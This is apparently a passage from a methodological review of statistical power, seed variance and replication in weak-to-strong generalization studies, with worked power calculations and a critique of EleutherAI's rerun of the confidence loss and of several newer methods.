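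Repeated attempts can help weak-to-strong studies that use written solutions, such as those on GSM8K, but not the two-way classification tasks of Burns and colleagues, where a trained student gives the same probability every time. For those tasks, researchers could instead average the probability that the student assigns to the correct answer. In one of Miller's examples, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rounding each one to right or wrong triples the variance. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that a probability-based score separated models better than accuracy did on most of 30 benchmarks. The drawback for weak-to-strong methods is that the confidence loss could raise such a score just by making the student surer of answers it already gets right.

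### Training runs

A similar calculation gives the number of training runs. Suppose the scores of each method vary between runs with standard deviation *s*, and researchers train each method *k* times. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is *s*√(2/*k*). Setting the true gain *δ* equal to 2.8 of these standard errors and solving for *k* gives

$$k \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

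runs per method. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this formula to reinforcement learning, where its authors measured a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. A 5-point gain then needs 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about a hundred. In the Greek experiments Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for 90% power and found that their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 seeds per method and an effect of 3.2 points about 40. They could afford neither.

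The formula treats *s* as known, but researchers estimate it from the same few runs. Correcting for this with the t-distribution raises the required lead. With three runs per method, the lead must exceed 2.78 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96. The table gives the number of runs per method needed for 80% power after this correction, with the power of the common three-runs-per-method design in brackets.

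| True gain (points) | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 2 | *s* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 (16%) | 64 (8%) | 253 (6%) | 1,006 (5%) |
| 1 | 6 (46%) | 17 (16%) | 64 (8%) | 253 (6%) |
| 2 | 3 (95%) | 6 (46%) | 17 (16%) | 64 (8%) |
| 3 | 2 (over 99%) | 4 (78%) | 9 (29%) | 29 (11%) |

A power of 5% is no higher than the false-alarm rate, so the experiments in the top right corner are practically worthless. Three runs per method can detect a gain of about 3.1 times *s*. Whether that is good enough depends on *s*, which varies widely even within one paper. In Jeon and colleagues' results for RAVEN, *s* was little more than 0.1 points on Amazon reviews, so three runs were plenty. On wildlife photographs it was nearly 4 points, so even ten runs could detect only gains of about 5 points or more.

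A small pilot study gives only a rough estimate of *s*. The three Greek runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but if scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for that figure runs from 2.3 to 27.7. The required number of runs grows with the square of *s*, so it is about 145 times larger at the top of the interval than at the bottom.

An experiment with too few seeds can miss a real effect. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared methods using five seeds each and found no significant difference in one noisy test environment. It then simulated the test, assuming that the baselines' worst-case results were 1.5 times those of the new method. The power was 33% with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. In a real comparison with fifteen seeds, the new method beat every baseline with p below 0.002.

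The required size also depends on which standard deviation goes into the formula. Many papers report an error bar from testing a single trained model several times. *Projected Distillation* (2026) distinguishes this from the spread between separately trained models, which was larger in its experiments, and uses that spread for claims about a method. The fluctuation of the score between checkpoints late in a single run could also be used, and measuring it requires no extra training. *What Broke & Why* rules it out for counting seeds, but Heineman and colleagues are more favourable. They trained ten language models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order, and found that benchmarks with large differences between runs also had large fluctuations between late checkpoints. The fluctuation can therefore help identify a noisy benchmark, but the correlation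 does not show that the two quantities are equal, and these were pretraining runs rather than short finetuning runs on weak labels.

Even the spread between seeds can understate how much results vary. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of models that operate a screen, crossed three independent draws of training data with eight seeds each. The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and the rest came from the data draw and leftover variation between runs. Someone who varied only the seed would have put too small an *s* into the formula and been far too confident in the result.

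In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor's labels are part of the training data. For a claim about weak supervision in general, ten students trained on the same set of labels are therefore closer to one independent run than to ten. Supervisors are small, so retraining them for every repetition takes little extra compute. Researchers who only want to compare two methods can save compute by cutting back on ceiling runs instead of reusing one set of labels.

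### Why more questions cannot replace more runs

An unlucky seed can lower a student's accuracy on all questions of a certain kind, including those that nobody has written yet. A longer test measures that student more precisely, but it measures the same unlucky student. With one run per method, the two sources of error add up as

$$\text{var}(\text{gain}) \approx \frac{d}{n} + 2s^2$$

where *s* is now the standard deviation between runs on an unlimited supply of questions. Only the first term shrinks as the test grows. Take the earlier example again, with its 2-point lead and a question error of 1.0 point, and suppose that *s* is 1 point. The standard error rises to 1.7 points, and chance would produce such a lead about one time in four. With 100,000 questions in place of 1,000, the standard error would still be 1.4 points and the lead would still not be significant.

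Wang explains that when a model samples a fresh answer to each question, luck on one question is independent of luck on the next, so it averages out over a long test. A training seed, however, affects all the answers together. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. A good test of methods should find such pairs equivalent. On nq, a question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than the false-alarm rate allows, so a significant result on the questions could reflect only the seed. Fewer pairs differed significantly on HellaSwag.

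*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports the smallest differences that its tests could detect in one set of experiments, with three pairs of training runs and 128 test tasks. McNemar's test on a single pair of runs could detect a difference of about 12 points. Pooling the three pairs as if they were 384 independent tasks would lower this to 7 points, which the authors call optimistic. They relied instead on tests that treated each pair of runs as one observation. The smallest difference these tests could detect ranged from 8 to 36 points, depending on the comparison.

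A larger test can be worse than a smaller one if the added questions are noisy. Heineman and colleagues ranked the subjects in MMLU by how well they separated models relative to the fluctuation between checkpoints. The top 16 subjects together did better by this measure than the full set. They also found that scores on BoolQ, one of the datasets that Lang and colleagues used, have little statistical error from the questions but swing widely between checkpoints. An error bar based on the number of questions would therefore be small despite those swings.

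### What low power does to a literature

Low power is usually presented as a risk of missing real improvements. For a reader of published papers the worse problem is that the improvements that do reach significance look larger than they are. Suppose a method truly gains 0.8 points and the standard error of the experiment is also 0.8 points, about what three runs per method give when *s* is 1. The result is significant only if the measured gain exceeds 1.6 points, twice the truth. That happens about 17% of the time, and the significant gains average about 2 points, or 2.5 times the true one. Card and colleagues use the term Type-M error for this exaggeration (M for magnitude), and Type-S error for a significant result with the wrong sign. For a normally distributed estimate the figures are:

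| True gain in standard errors | Power | Average exaggeration of significant results | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times | 1% |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 times | under 0.1% |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.1 times | under 0.1% |

In Card and colleagues' simulation with 500 questions, the true gain was 2 points and the significant results averaged almost 4.

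A second research group that repeats the 0.8-point experiment at the same size will find 0.8 points on average and will usually report that the method failed to replicate, even if both groups worked carefully. This could explain why some weak-to-strong gains shrank or vanished when later authors reran the method, though later authors who tuned a competitor's method poorly would see the same result.

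Low power also raises the share of significant results that are entirely false. If 20 of 100 new methods really work, experiments with 17% power will find a significant gain for between three and four of them. Two of the 80 useless methods will also show a significant gain by luck, so more than a third of the apparent successes are false. At 80% power the share would be about one in nine. The figure of 20 in 100 is only illustrative, and a lower one would raise both shares.

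The factor of 2.5 applies to results that had to pass a significance test, and the weak-to-strong papers in the earlier comparison reported no such tests. If authors publish whenever the new method comes out ahead, a true gain of one standard error appears, on average, about 1.3 times its true size. But half of all methods with no true gain would also be published, with an average apparent gain of 0.8 standard errors.

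### How to establish a small gain

Small gains may still be real and important. A developer choosing between two training methods that cost the same should take the one that scored higher, even if the difference is not statistically significant, because that method is more likely to be better. Researchers who want to claim that a method works need stronger evidence, which they can get in three ways without training hundreds of models.

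Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes training the baseline and the new method with the same seed and analysing the difference within each pair. If the paired scores have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number of runs falls from 16(*s*/*δ*)² to 16(1 − *ρ*)(*s*/*δ*)², so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Using the same seed does not guarantee any correlation, since the new method may change the course of training after a few steps. In weak-to-strong experiments, pairing runs that share a supervisor is more promising, because a bad supervisor hurts both students.

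*DISCOVER* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for models that handle text and images, shows that three paired runs can be enough to detect a gain of a few points. With 10% of the available data, the new method beat random selection by an average of 3.25 points, and the differences were consistent enough to give a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.4 points. With 5% of the data, the average gain was about 3 points, but the scores varied much more and three runs were too few to establish a gain.

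When runs are few, pairing can make a gain harder to detect, because three pairs leave less information for estimating the spread than six separate runs. By the t-test, pairing three runs improves the minimum detectable effect only if the correlation is above about 0.56. Du's own significance test is stricter. It flips the signs of the differences in every possible way and counts how often the average is at least as large in size as the real one. Three differences have only eight sign patterns, and two of them (all positive and all negative) always count, so p cannot fall below 0.25. Du trained small image and text classifiers with modifications that should help slightly, and measured gains of 0.6 to 1.8 points, none of which could have reached significance with three pairs. On news headlines, an ordinary t-test gave p = 0.003 for a gain of 1.0 point, which may well be real. Du suggests that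 five or more seeds would make the procedure useful, but five pairs cannot bring p below 0.0625, so significance at the 0.05 level requires at least six.

Pooling over datasets is probably the most practical option for weak-to-strong research, where the standard tasks are cheap and numerous. If a method's gain has a standard error of 1.5 points on each of 22 datasets and the errors are independent, the average gain has a standard error of 0.32 and the minimum detectable effect is about 0.9 points. This calculation assumes that the method helps equally everywhere. If the true gain varies between datasets with a standard deviation of *τ*, the standard error of the average over *m* datasets becomes

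$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{SE}^2 + \tau^2}{m}}$$

and with *τ* = 2 points the minimum rises to 1.5. A t-test that treats each dataset's gain as one observation includes this variation automatically. A cruder check counts wins, and 17 out of 22 would be significant.

Results from datasets of very different sizes need to be weighted when they are combined. Wang notes that an unweighted average of a test of about 10,000 questions and one of about 100 is likely to be worse than the large test alone. Wang suggests dividing each gain by its standard error, adding up the results and dividing the total by the square root of the number of datasets. Sixteen datasets with a gain of 0.7 standard errors each would give a combined score of 2.8, which is strong evidence.

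Pooling works only if researchers choose the datasets before seeing the results and report every one, because dropping a few failures would bring back the exaggeration. Pooling also doesn't average out errors that the datasets share. If one pair of pretrained models suits the method, all 22 gains will be too high, and researchers can discover this only by testing other pairs. EleutherAI's replication applied several methods to 21 datasets, so it is much more sensitive to small average gains than a paper that uses three.

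Small gains can matter because they can add up. Ten independent gains of half a point would make 5 points, provided that each gain is real and survives in combination with the others. A lenient check can credit gains that aren't real. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a proposal for paying people who improve a shared training recipe, cites a study that ran unchanged code 693 times. Based on those runs, a check that used one seed and required only a small improvement would have credited about one in seven useless changes. It is also doubtful that gains from weak-to-strong methods would survive in combination, since many of these methods clean up the same weak labels and may correct the same mistakes.

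Testing the combination takes far fewer runs than testing its parts. When *s* is 1 point, establishing a single half-point gain takes 64 runs per method, while establishing a combined gain of 5 points over naive finetuning takes only three. But three runs would not show which of the ten changes contributed. To find that out, researchers have to remove the changes one at a time, which requires the larger experiment.

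## Direct replications of weak-to-strong results

Several groups have rerun the confidence loss, which also has the largest gain originally claimed for any weak-to-strong method. Burns and colleagues found that it raised the median PGR across 22 language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when they paired their smallest supervisor with their largest student. A gain of that size is easy to detect, and replications can test whether the loss also helps with other models, code and experimenters.

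### How the confidence loss works

Naive finetuning pushes the student's prediction on each training example towards the weak label. The confidence loss pushes it towards a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\,f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x),\,\hat f_t(x)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is smallest when a prediction matches its target. *f*(*x*) is the student's probability that example *x* belongs to the class "correct", and *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) is the weak label. *f̂*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if it exceeds a threshold *t* and to 0 otherwise. The weight *α* determines how much the student's own answer counts.

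The two terms are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with the target (1 − *α*)*f*<sub>w</sub> + *αf̂*<sub>t</sub>. Suppose the weak label is 0.1, the student's prediction is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, so *f̂*<sub>t</sub> is 1. Naive finetuning pulls the student from 0.8 towards 0.1, even if the supervisor is wrong. With *α* = 0.5 the target is 0.55, which lowers the student's confidence without changing its answer. With *α* = 0.75 the target is 0.775, close to the student's original prediction. When *α* is at least 0.5, no weak label can move the target across 0.5.

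The loss also protects the student's mistakes, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. That is unlikely at the start of training, before the student has learned the task. Burns and colleagues therefore raised *α* gradually over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They also set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "correct", which keeps the student from drifting towards the same answer for everything. This relies on knowing that the classes were balanced, which naive finetuning doesn't use. Setting the threshold this way had little effect in most cases but made a significant difference in a few.

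In the original experiments, the loss improved results on most datasets and, as intended, led students to copy fewer of their supervisor's mistakes. But it did slightly worse than naive finetuning for small students, and it helped little or hurt results when supervisor and student were close in size.

### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. It trained them on 25 datasets: the 22 original ones, a second version of one of these (SciQ), and two others. It trained each model for three epochs and chose the student's checkpoint by how well it fitted weak labels on a separate validation set, without using the ground truth.

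The scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), not accuracies. An AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen correct item higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On four datasets, OpenBookQA and three parts of ETHICS, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999. That is surprisingly high for a supervisor of this size and may mean that something in the converted questions revealed the answers. EleutherAI excluded these four datasets because they had no gap between supervisor and ceiling to recover.

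PGR was positive on each of the other 21 datasets. If students were as likely to score below their supervisor as above it, this would happen about once in two million tries. The result strongly supports the claim that students outperform their supervisors, although it is not strictly about naive finetuning, because EleutherAI trained its students with the confidence loss by default.

The evidence for the confidence loss itself is much weaker. EleutherAI compared it with plain cross-entropy, using *α* = 0.5 and setting the threshold at the median of the student's last 32 predictions. EleutherAI's code stores the supervisor's predictions and reuses them across experiments, so both students can learn from the same weak labels. The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets. A one-sided paired t-test gave p = .135 and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave p = .079. EleutherAI concluded that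 the loss may have a small positive effect at this scale but that the evidence is weak.

### Sixteen wins and no significant gain

The confidence loss won on 16 of the 21 datasets, which looks like better evidence than that. EleutherAI did not report a sign test, which counts wins and ignores their size, but it is easy to calculate. If each method were equally likely to win on any dataset, the probability of the confidence loss winning on 16 or more would be .013.

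The three tests differ in how much weight they give to the size of each win or loss. The t-test uses the actual differences in score. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by absolute size, then compares the ranks of the wins and losses. The p-values rise as size gets more weight, which means that the losses were larger than the typical win.

The p-values imply that the losses tended to be larger than the wins. With 21 datasets, a Wilcoxon p of .079 means that the five losses had an average rank of about 15, where 21 is the largest difference, and the 16 wins had an average rank of about 10. The t-test's p of .135 means that the average gain was only 1.1 standard errors, so the standard deviation of the gains across datasets was about four times their average. For example, sixteen wins of 1 point and five losses of 2 points would give an average gain of only 0.3 points.

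So the loss probably helped slightly on most of these datasets, but its average effect could be zero. The sign test is also somewhat weaker evidence than its p-value implies, because it is the most favourable of three tests, EleutherAI tried three modified losses, and the two versions of SciQ are hardly independent. Multiplying the p-value by three to correct for the three losses gives .04.

But the replication did not show that the loss is useless. The 95% interval for the average gain runs from a drop almost as large as the observed gain to a gain nearly three times as large. A method that usually helps a little and sometimes hurts by a larger amount could still be useful to someone who can check each result against correct answers and discard the failures. People supervising a superhuman model would not have those answers. EleutherAI draws a similar lesson from the variation in its results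 across datasets, and argues that weak-to-strong training needs a more reliable signal than ordinary human labels to verify that a model has generalised as intended.

### The other modifications

EleutherAI tried two further losses, and neither was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy. One uses the student's unrounded probability in place of the rounded answer, which penalises uncertainty more gently. The other trains the student only on examples it is still unsure about.

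EleutherAI also tried having the strong student relabel its own training data, then training a fresh copy of the strong model on the new labels. The first student is usually more accurate than the supervisor, so the copy trains on better labels than the first student did, and even a copy that imitated them perfectly would be no worse than the first student. EleutherAI ran two rounds of this and found no consistent improvement.

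The remaining experiments used probes, simple classifiers that take the strong model's internal activations as input. One kind gave each example the typical weak label of its 50 nearest neighbours, and the other was a logistic regression. EleutherAI tried using the probes' predictions directly, training students on them instead of the weak labels, and removing the 10% of examples where the predictions differed most from the weak labels. These methods occasionally beat the ordinary student, but they did badly on many datasets. Changing the number of neighbours, the strength of the regularisation or the layer of the model didn't obviously help.

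Many of the newer papers' methods also remove or replace suspicious weak labels, and EleutherAI's filtering result is a reason to doubt that removing such labels helps in general. However, EleutherAI did not test the newer filters, which rely on the supervisor's consistency across wordings or on the student's confidence rather than on probes.

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That would explain why so many different changes failed. Alternatively, some of the changes may help, but by too little to detect with 21 datasets.

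### Whether the models were too small

The main defence of the original claim is that Burns and colleagues had already found little benefit at this scale. EleutherAI makes this point itself, marking the region of the original plot that corresponds to this scale, where the plot also shows hardly any effect. To locate the region, it assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion weights and that training compute grows with the square of model size. By this estimate, Llama 3 8B corresponds to a student with about 0.002% of GPT-4's compute and has only about 250 times the compute of its supervisor. The rise to nearly 0.8 came from GPT-4 itself, which had about ten million times its supervisor's compute.

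This defence is mostly right. An uncertain gain with an 8-billion-weight student cannot refute a large gain with GPT-4, and Burns and colleagues said that none of their methods worked in every setting. But the size estimate is rough because it assumes that training text grows in proportion to model size. Developers trained recent small models such as Llama 3 8B on far more text than that. Llama 3 8B's true compute is therefore higher than estimated, and the comparison may belong at a higher-compute point on the plot, where the loss helped more. The choice of AUC could also have hidden some benefit, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks its answers and would not reflect any accuracy gained by balancing the two classes.

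The defence also leaves the claim about large models without independent support. Outside researchers cannot repeat the original experiment, because OpenAI has not released the models. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), for example, finetuned GPT-4o mini, whose weights are closed, so it could not use a custom loss. It instead gave each training question two answers, one from the weak teacher and one from the strong model. This improved accuracy, but the student learned less of the style the teacher was meant to pass on. The workaround was reasonable, but it did not test the confidence loss.

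The obvious next step is a test on large open models. By EleutherAI's rule, Llama 3.1 405B would correspond to a student with about 4% of GPT-4's compute, more than two thousand times the figure for Llama 3 8B. Finetuning it on 22 datasets with each loss would be expensive, but a well-funded laboratory could afford it.

### Other reruns

OpenAI published code for the experiment, but Burns and colleagues warn in its notes that the code is "not well tested" and that its settings differ from those in the paper. They promise similar results only with large gaps between models and several seeds, so a single run with two small models can't count as a failed replication. The notes include a sample command that supervises GPT-2 large with GPT-2 medium and tests on 100 questions, which is enough to check that the program works but far too few to detect a small gain.

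The forum tutorial *Getting started with AI alignment research* reports results from running this code with a small fix for newer software libraries. GPT-2 scored 65.0% as the supervisor, GPT-2 medium scored 65.5% as the student, and the ceiling was 69.9%, for a PGR of 0.10. A second copy of GPT-2 trained on the same weak labels scored 65.2%, so using a larger student added only 0.3 points. At a discordance rate of 0.15, detecting a true lead of half a point would take about 47,000 test questions.

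Jeon and colleagues used OpenAI's own implementation of the confidence loss, and it did worse than naive finetuning in most of their text comparisons. The differences ranged from 0.6 points worse to 0.3 points better, with an average of 0.2 points worse. The largest student was Meditron-70B, a medical model with 70 billion weights, trained with a supervisor of half a billion. The student scored 27.5% with the confidence loss and 27.6% without it. Of the reruns, this one comes closest to testing a large gap between supervisor and student, but it is not very informative because the supervisor scored only 25.7% and the student learned little under either loss.

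The loss did better on images. It raised accuracy on ImageNet from 66.8% to 68.3%, averaged over ten runs, and by about 1 point on wildlife photographs and on medical images from different hospitals. It lowered accuracy on satellite images by about 1 point.

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight benefit for GPT-2 models on CAI-Harmless, a reward-modelling dataset about harmlessness. The experiment used a weight of *α* = 0.2 because the batches were small and a heavier weight risked destabilising training. At that weight, a confident supervisor's label can still outweigh the student's own prediction when they disagree, so the loss works somewhat differently than in the original experiments.

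The claim that students outperform their supervisors has held up much better. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used EleutherAI's setup with four supervisors, three students and 15 datasets, for 180 training runs. The students averaged 75.1% before training. Compared with that baseline, the supervisors scored 4.1 points higher, the trained students 7.4 and the ceilings 11.2. These averages give a PGR of about 0.46. All the students were trained with the confidence loss, so the experiment does not show whether the loss contributed.

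The same study offers one reason replications with different models may disagree. Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between this overlap and the gain was −0.85, though it weakened to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Two groups that choose different pairs of models can therefore get different results without either making an error.

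*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, a 2025 workshop paper, extends the basic finding to three further areas. Two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days improving four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, though they aimed to set a benchmark rather than replicate an earlier result.

Few studies have directly replicated weak-to-strong results. EleutherAI's post appears to be the only study between 2024 and 2026 that set out to repeat weak-to-strong methods and tested the differences for significance. Most of the other evidence comes from authors who needed a method to compare with their own. The newer methods with gains of a few points seem to have had no independent replication. Forums do publish failed replications of other alignment results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, for example, reports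 400 trials that all failed to reproduce signs of introspection found in Anthropic's models. There seems to be no comparable post about a weak-to-strong method.

### The debate over replication

Alignment researchers have discussed on their forums whether to pay for more replication work. One complained that colleagues were struggling to replicate several well-received safety papers, and that one popular result held only under a very specific evaluation setup. The proposal was to hire a small team of early-career researchers for about $200,000 a year, based on an estimate that one person could check a paper in 10 to 25 hours. Another researcher said they would probably give at least $100,000 to an organisation that did this well.

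Others agreed that many papers don't replicate but pointed out that a result often replicates only in part, and whether this is a problem depends on what the original paper claimed. For example, the small effect that EleutherAI found for the confidence loss would be a failure for a method advertised as a general improvement, but it is about what Burns and colleagues reported for small models. One participant also advised asking the original authors about missing details before declaring a failure.

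The cost estimate is probably too low for replicating gains of a few points. Ten to 25 hours may be enough to run someone's code and find an obvious error, but a single rerun is weak evidence about a 1-point gain when scores vary by a point between seeds. A smaller offer in the same discussion promised $250 for an honest attempt and another $250 if the paper didn't replicate, with a third party as judge. Doubling the pay for a negative result gives replicators a reason to want one, and they could easily get it by running an underpowered experiment.

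Hullman (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, arguing that replicability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a claim to be true. She is criticizing automated reviewing systems that would use replication and similar checks to decide which papers deserve attention. A real improvement may fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small or too sensitive to implementation details. Test data that leaked into training, or a poorly tuned baseline that everyone uses for comparison, can also make a false improvement replicate every time.

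The criterion for a successful replication is also somewhat arbitrary. If the original gain was significant and the repeated one was not, the two results may still agree within their errors. EleutherAI's three p-values show that even within one experiment, whether a gain counts as significant can depend on the choice of test.

Hullman has similar doubts about robustness checks, in which researchers repeat an analysis under many settings. If a method wins under 80% of the settings, that does not mean the claim is 80% likely to be true, because researchers chose the settings rather than sampling them at random, and some settings may share the same flaw.

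These objections are sound, but they only count against using replication as a pass mark. Hullman accepts that authors' own code and data should reproduce their published numbers, as a basic check on a paper's integrity. The warning about shared flaws matters most for weak-to-strong research, where many groups start from OpenAI's datasets, code and default settings. If those defaults suit a new method better than they suit naive finetuning, every group that keeps them will find the same gain. Running more seeds would only make that gain look more certain, so a useful replication also has to retune the baseline.

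## Experiments that repeat training with new seeds

The most direct test of a reported gain is to train both methods again with new seeds. Few weak-to-strong papers report how much their scores change across seeds, so most of the evidence comes from similar kinds of training. Self-training is the closest, because the model learns from its own answers and some of them are wrong, as some weak labels are.

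### Self-training on majority-vote answers

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied two kinds of self-training on mathematics problems in *Phantom Gains*, using the open model Qwen3-8B and LoRA adapters. In STaR, the model writes several solutions to each problem and learns from those whose final answer matches the ground truth. Majority-vote training replaces the ground truth with a label, the model's most common answer across eight attempts at the problem, and the model learns from the solutions that reached that answer. These labels were right 91% to 95% of the time in the main experiment and 70% to 81% in one with harder problems.

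To tell real changes from noise, Xu and colleagues measured a null, the result their analysis gives when nothing has changed. They evaluated an untrained copy of the model in the same way as the trained ones, with 128 attempts at each problem, and computed every statistic as if it had been trained. Each training run also starts with an evaluation of the untrained model, which they could reuse for the null without extra computation. On 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, they had eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 110 ordered before-and-after pairs.

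One current statistic counts the problems a model never solved before training but solved at least once afterwards. In one comparison, the untrained model "gained" 7 of 25 such problems. Requiring two correct attempts reduced the count to zero in that comparison, but across all 110 pairs the untrained model still gained about 6%. A single measurement of the null can therefore also mislead, and Xu and colleagues needed about nine evaluations before theirs stabilized.

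This null includes noise from evaluation but not from training, because the untrained copy is always the same model. Evaluation noise was small with 128 attempts per problem, and the untrained model's average on AIME stayed between 17.5% and 18.0%. Scores varied much more when training was repeated. Over three seeds in the main experiment, STaR raised accuracy by 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points (standard deviation 0.8), while majority-vote training changed it by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points (standard deviation 3.5). On AIME, the changes from majority-vote training were +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points.

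A researcher who ran only the first seed would have reported that majority-vote training, which uses no ground truth, gained 4 points, not far behind STaR. With the second seed, the same method did worse than no training. The first seed's gains match those on a larger set of 1,163 problems, so they may not have been measured on the 175 problems used for the other two seeds. But the result also reverses on the 175 problems shared by all three seeds, where majority-vote training gained 20 problems and lost 11 with the first seed, gained 19 and lost 29 with the second, and gained 18 and lost 24 with the third.

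The imperfect labels may have caused this instability, since STaR had correct ones, but three runs per method are too few to establish that. If both methods were equally variable, standard deviations this far apart would still occur about 9% of the time. Unlike weak labels, these labels also come from the student itself, which produces new ones each round, so a bad round can make the next one worse.

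Xu and colleagues saw a more extreme case of this when they used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning. Three runs received the same problems in the same order. After one update, one run had risen from 18% to 30% on AIME, another from 18% to 21%, and the third scored zero because it repeated itself endlessly. All three eventually broke down in this way, so the configuration was responsible for the failure, but its timing depended on the seed. In the run that had reached 30%, the majority vote became more accurate and more unanimous just as the model was breaking down, so someone without the ground truth would have seen nothing wrong in those figures.

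### Nine headline comparisons with three seeds

On-policy distillation trains a student on its own outputs, with a teacher model supplying the probability it would give each token (a word or part of a word). Two losses are common: one trains the student to cover all the outputs the teacher gives a substantial probability, and the other steers it towards the teacher's most probable outputs. A static baseline mixes the two losses in a fixed proportion, while a gated method changes the proportion from token to token. *A Unified Per-Token Gating Family for On-Policy Distillation* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared many gated methods on three tweet-classification tasks: emotion, hate and offensive language. The teacher was stronger than the student, the reverse of weak-to-strong supervision, but short classification tasks are also standard in weak-to-strong papers.

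With one seed, the more elaborate gates beat simpler ones in 33 of 36 comparisons, and gated methods beat static baselines in 19 of 26. Wu and colleagues then picked nine headline comparisons and trained both methods in each with three seeds. All nine differences kept their direction, eight favouring the more elaborate method, but each shrank by a factor of 1.5 to 3.1 and none was significant. The largest gain fell from 4.2 points to 1.7.

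Even these figures are too favourable, because each three-seed average includes the original result that made the comparison look interesting. Wu and colleagues report the accuracy for every seed, so the original can be left out. The eight positive gains averaged 2.4 points with the original seed and only 0.3 points with the two new ones. Of the 16 new differences, nine favoured the elaborate method and seven its competitor. Some comparisons share training runs, so these are not 16 independent tests, but they give little reason to believe in any gain of more than a fraction of a point.

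Seed variation also differed widely. On emotion and offensive language, the static baselines had a standard deviation of 0.20 points, while the gated methods compared with them had standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.8. Wu and colleagues conclude that gating makes training more sensitive to the seed. This is plausible, but it does not hold throughout their data, since the static baseline on hate varied by 1.42 points and one gated method on emotion varied by only 0.33.

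Unequal variation matters because picking the best of many single runs favours methods whose scores vary more between seeds. Suppose 13 equally good configurations each get one run. If the standard deviation is 1.8 points, the best run will score about 3 points above its configuration's true average. If it is 0.2 points, the best run will score about 0.3 points above. Wu and colleagues found that the configurations with the largest single-seed gains were among the most variable.

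The gated method's higher variability also makes error bars wrong if researchers repeat only the baseline. If they assume that both methods have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, they get a standard error of 0.3 for the difference between two single runs. If the gated method's standard deviation is actually 1.8, the standard error is 1.8. It is most efficient to divide a fixed number of runs in proportion to the standard deviations, which here would mean nine runs of the gated method for each run of the baseline. Variability is also a drawback in itself for weak-to-strong supervision, because its intended users would have no ground truth to help them recognise a bad run.

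Some new methods vary about as much between seeds as the methods they are compared with, and some gains are much larger than that variation. In *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a new distillation method averaged 51.6% over five benchmarks and the ordinary method averaged 44.4%, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.16 across three seeds. Smaller gains can also persist when training is repeated. *SD-Search* (2026) trained models to answer questions using a search engine, with five seeds per method. The new method beat one baseline by 2.4 points, which is almost five standard errors of the difference, given a standard deviation of 0.8 for each method. It scored 0.1 points below another baseline.

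### Re-evaluating models without retraining them

Scores can also change without retraining. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated published models on mathematics tests, using the seed to control the random choice of words when a model writes its solution. Across 20 repetitions, they reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and scores varied most on two tests of 30 and 40 questions. On a test of 500 questions, one small model's standard deviation was 0.3 points.

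Decoding settings mattered about as much. Changing the temperature, which sets how random the word choice is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes unlikely words, moved them by up to 8. Scores also fell when the prompt left out the format a model had learned in training, or when a length limit cut off long solutions. The same model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points between five computer clusters. If each cluster's figure averages ten repetitions, as was usual in the study, chance alone would produce a range of about 4 points, so hardware probably caused only part of the difference.

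Always choosing the most likely word doesn't make a model's answers fully repeatable. Xu and colleagues tested this on 200 problems with an untrained model. Between two passes, 8% of the verdicts changed when the server handled 64 requests at once, and 2% changed when it handled one at a time.

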